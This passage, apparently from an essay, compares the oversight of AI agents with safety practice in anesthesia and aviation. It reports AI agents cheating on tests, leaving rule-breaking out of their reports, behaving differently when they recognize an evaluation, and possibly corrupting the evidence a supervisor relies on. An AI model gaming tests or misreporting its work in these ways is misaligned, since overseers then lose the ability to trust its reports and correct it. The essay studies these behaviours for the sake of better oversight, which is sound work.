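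The company would then have to resist using every improvement to add more agents. APSF's 1987 article warned against treating safety technology as a way to speed up or expand production, and blamed a false sense of security for disasters including Chernobyl. If a better display halves the errors a supervisor misses per agent, but the company then doubles the number of agents, the supervisor misses as many errors as before.

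### Knowing enough to judge the work

Anesthetists never understood their patients completely. The same 1987 article attributed some accidents to uncertainty about individual patients' bodies and limited ways to monitor them. But anesthetists train for years in the relevant physiology, and a flat carbon dioxide trace needs urgent attention in any patient.

People often hand an agent work that they couldn't do themselves. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when to act and enough control to do so. A stop button gives an overseer control but doesn't help them understand the agent's work.

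Expertise matters most when the quality of the work can't be tested automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff could recognize a useless evaluation because they design evaluations for a living. A manager without that background might have accepted one that was well written and neatly formatted.

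Models remain weakest at some of the work that is hardest for a non-expert to check. Companies can automate the checks a program can perform and should save their experts' time for the rest. If nobody at a company would recognize a bad result, the company shouldn't count human approval as a safeguard.

In *The Cognitive Transaction*, anesthesia researchers Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) argue that what researchers know about AI in radiology or oncology "does not translate cleanly" to the operating room, where consequences unfold in seconds. If findings don't transfer easily between hospital departments, a software company should test findings from anesthesia on its own supervisors before relying on them.

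### Lessons that expire

Malpractice claims took five years to reach the Closed Claims database, which was tolerable because many of the machines in the files were still in use. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind over nine days in November 2026. With the same delay, a report of an agent incident would probably involve a model that nobody runs any more.

A company also cannot assume that a new model will behave like its close relatives. In Gray Swan's runs, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated 18.6% of the time, while Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days later, cheated 8.0% of the time.

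Findings about people should last longer than findings about models, because human attention doesn't change with each software release. A company could record whether each lesson depends on the model, the harness or the supervisor, and repeat the model tests with every new version. The lessons about supervisors also need an occasional check, because a supervisor who used to catch one error a day may be less alert once agents improve and there is only one a month.

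### What agents allow that patients don't

An agent's logs are the flight recorder that Cooper wanted, and investigators can use them to answer questions that come up later. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, searched for cheating in logs from agent tests that had been run for other purposes. People confirmed each case the search tool found, but the tool may have missed others.

With AI agents, researchers can also repeat a situation and change one thing. Kouremetis gave every model the same 23 tasks under each set of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. A large developer can randomly assign its users to different interfaces and reach the sample size that the Danish oximetry trial lacked.

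Replay and trials can be less reliable for studying AI agents than for studying patients. Anthropic notes that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation, whereas a patient's lungs work the same way in a study as outside it. A planted danger is therefore better evidence about the supervisor, who may not know which prompt is the test, than about the agent. Investigators should give more weight to logs of real work when studying the agent.

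A supervisor can usually pause an agent and ask a colleague for advice, but an anesthetist whose patient has stopped breathing must act immediately. Stopping an agent usually only delays its work, unless it has started jobs on other computers. Supervisors of agents may therefore need fewer drills in reacting quickly than anesthetists do, and more practice in recognizing when to stop and think.

Another advantage is that a single update can correct a misleading prompt for every user at once, but a bad change can spread just as quickly. Releasing each change to a random tenth of users first would limit the damage and also provide a trial.

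### Aviation as a rival model

Aviation is the obvious alternative to anesthesia as a source of lessons, and medicine has already borrowed from it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues trace surgical checklists, simulator training and medicine's approach to incident reporting back to flight safety.

Aviation is closer to AI agent oversight than anesthesia is in one respect, because a pilot using autopilot supervises a machine that steers toward a goal someone has set, while an anesthetist uses machines to look after a patient. Aviation accidents can also resemble failures of agent oversight. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed without realizing that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

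Aviation mainly adds attention to lost skills. Anesthetists kept giving anesthetics as their monitors improved, whereas a pilot who always uses the autopilot flies less, and a programmer who always uses an agent writes less code. Ong and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they started using it.

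Airlines deal with this by having pilots practice flying by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low, and the European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Pilots also record altitude, fuel and time to destination at intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which keeps them involved while the automation flies. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step until they regain control.

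Supervisors of agents could copy most of these routines. A programmer could do some tasks without the agent and, during a long run, note at set points what the agent should have finished by then. A supervisor who can't explain what an agent is doing could switch from automatic checks to manual approval, or stop the agent. Nobody seems to have tested these routines with people who supervise agents, and the case for them rests mostly on pilots' experience.

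Other parts of aviation's success would be harder to copy. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use them outside those limits. Engineers can state such limits because aircraft are standardized and the automation fails in known ways. Ong and colleagues say it is an open question whether engineers can set equally clear limits for a language model. The 1987 article in APSF's newsletter also credited aviation's safety to intensive research on aircraft design, centralized air-traffic control and "a large regulatory bureaucracy", none of which AI agents have on a comparable scale.

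Like anesthesia, aviation is least useful as a model for overseeing agents that break a rule to achieve a goal and then leave that out of their reports. An autothrottle can confuse a pilot, but it doesn't do this. Financial auditing is probably a better model for such agents, because auditors don't accept a company's own account of its finances without independent evidence.

### Two conclusions about interface reform

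People can accept all these differences and still disagree about how much to expect from better oversight interfaces.

Supporters can argue that interface reform is the neglected remedy. Routine monitoring could have caught every incident in METR's catalogue if somebody had applied it. Ordinary accidents can happen without deception. Grigorev's agent, for example, proposed the command that destroyed his database before running it. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Warner and colleagues predict that, however well the models perform, misplaced trust and confusing interfaces will keep causing failures in the operating room until researchers study how clinicians and AI work together.

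Skeptics can reply that an interface cannot protect a supervisor from an agent that misleads them. If the agent has shaped the evidence on display, a clearer display may only make the supervisor more confident. AISI can often detect cheating by combining an automated monitor with human review, but it expects these methods may become less effective as models improve. It considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental fix, but developers have known about the behavior for more than a year and their models still cheat.

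The skeptics are right about an agent that can corrupt every source of evidence its supervisor has. None of the incidents METR found went that far, though such an agent would be the hardest to find. Supervisors still have logs that agents haven't managed to falsify, and anyone who looked could have seen much of the known harm. Interface reform is therefore worth doing immediately, but better screens don't justify giving agents wider access. Withholding the credential for a customer database prevents an agent from deleting it, even if the agent's report is false.
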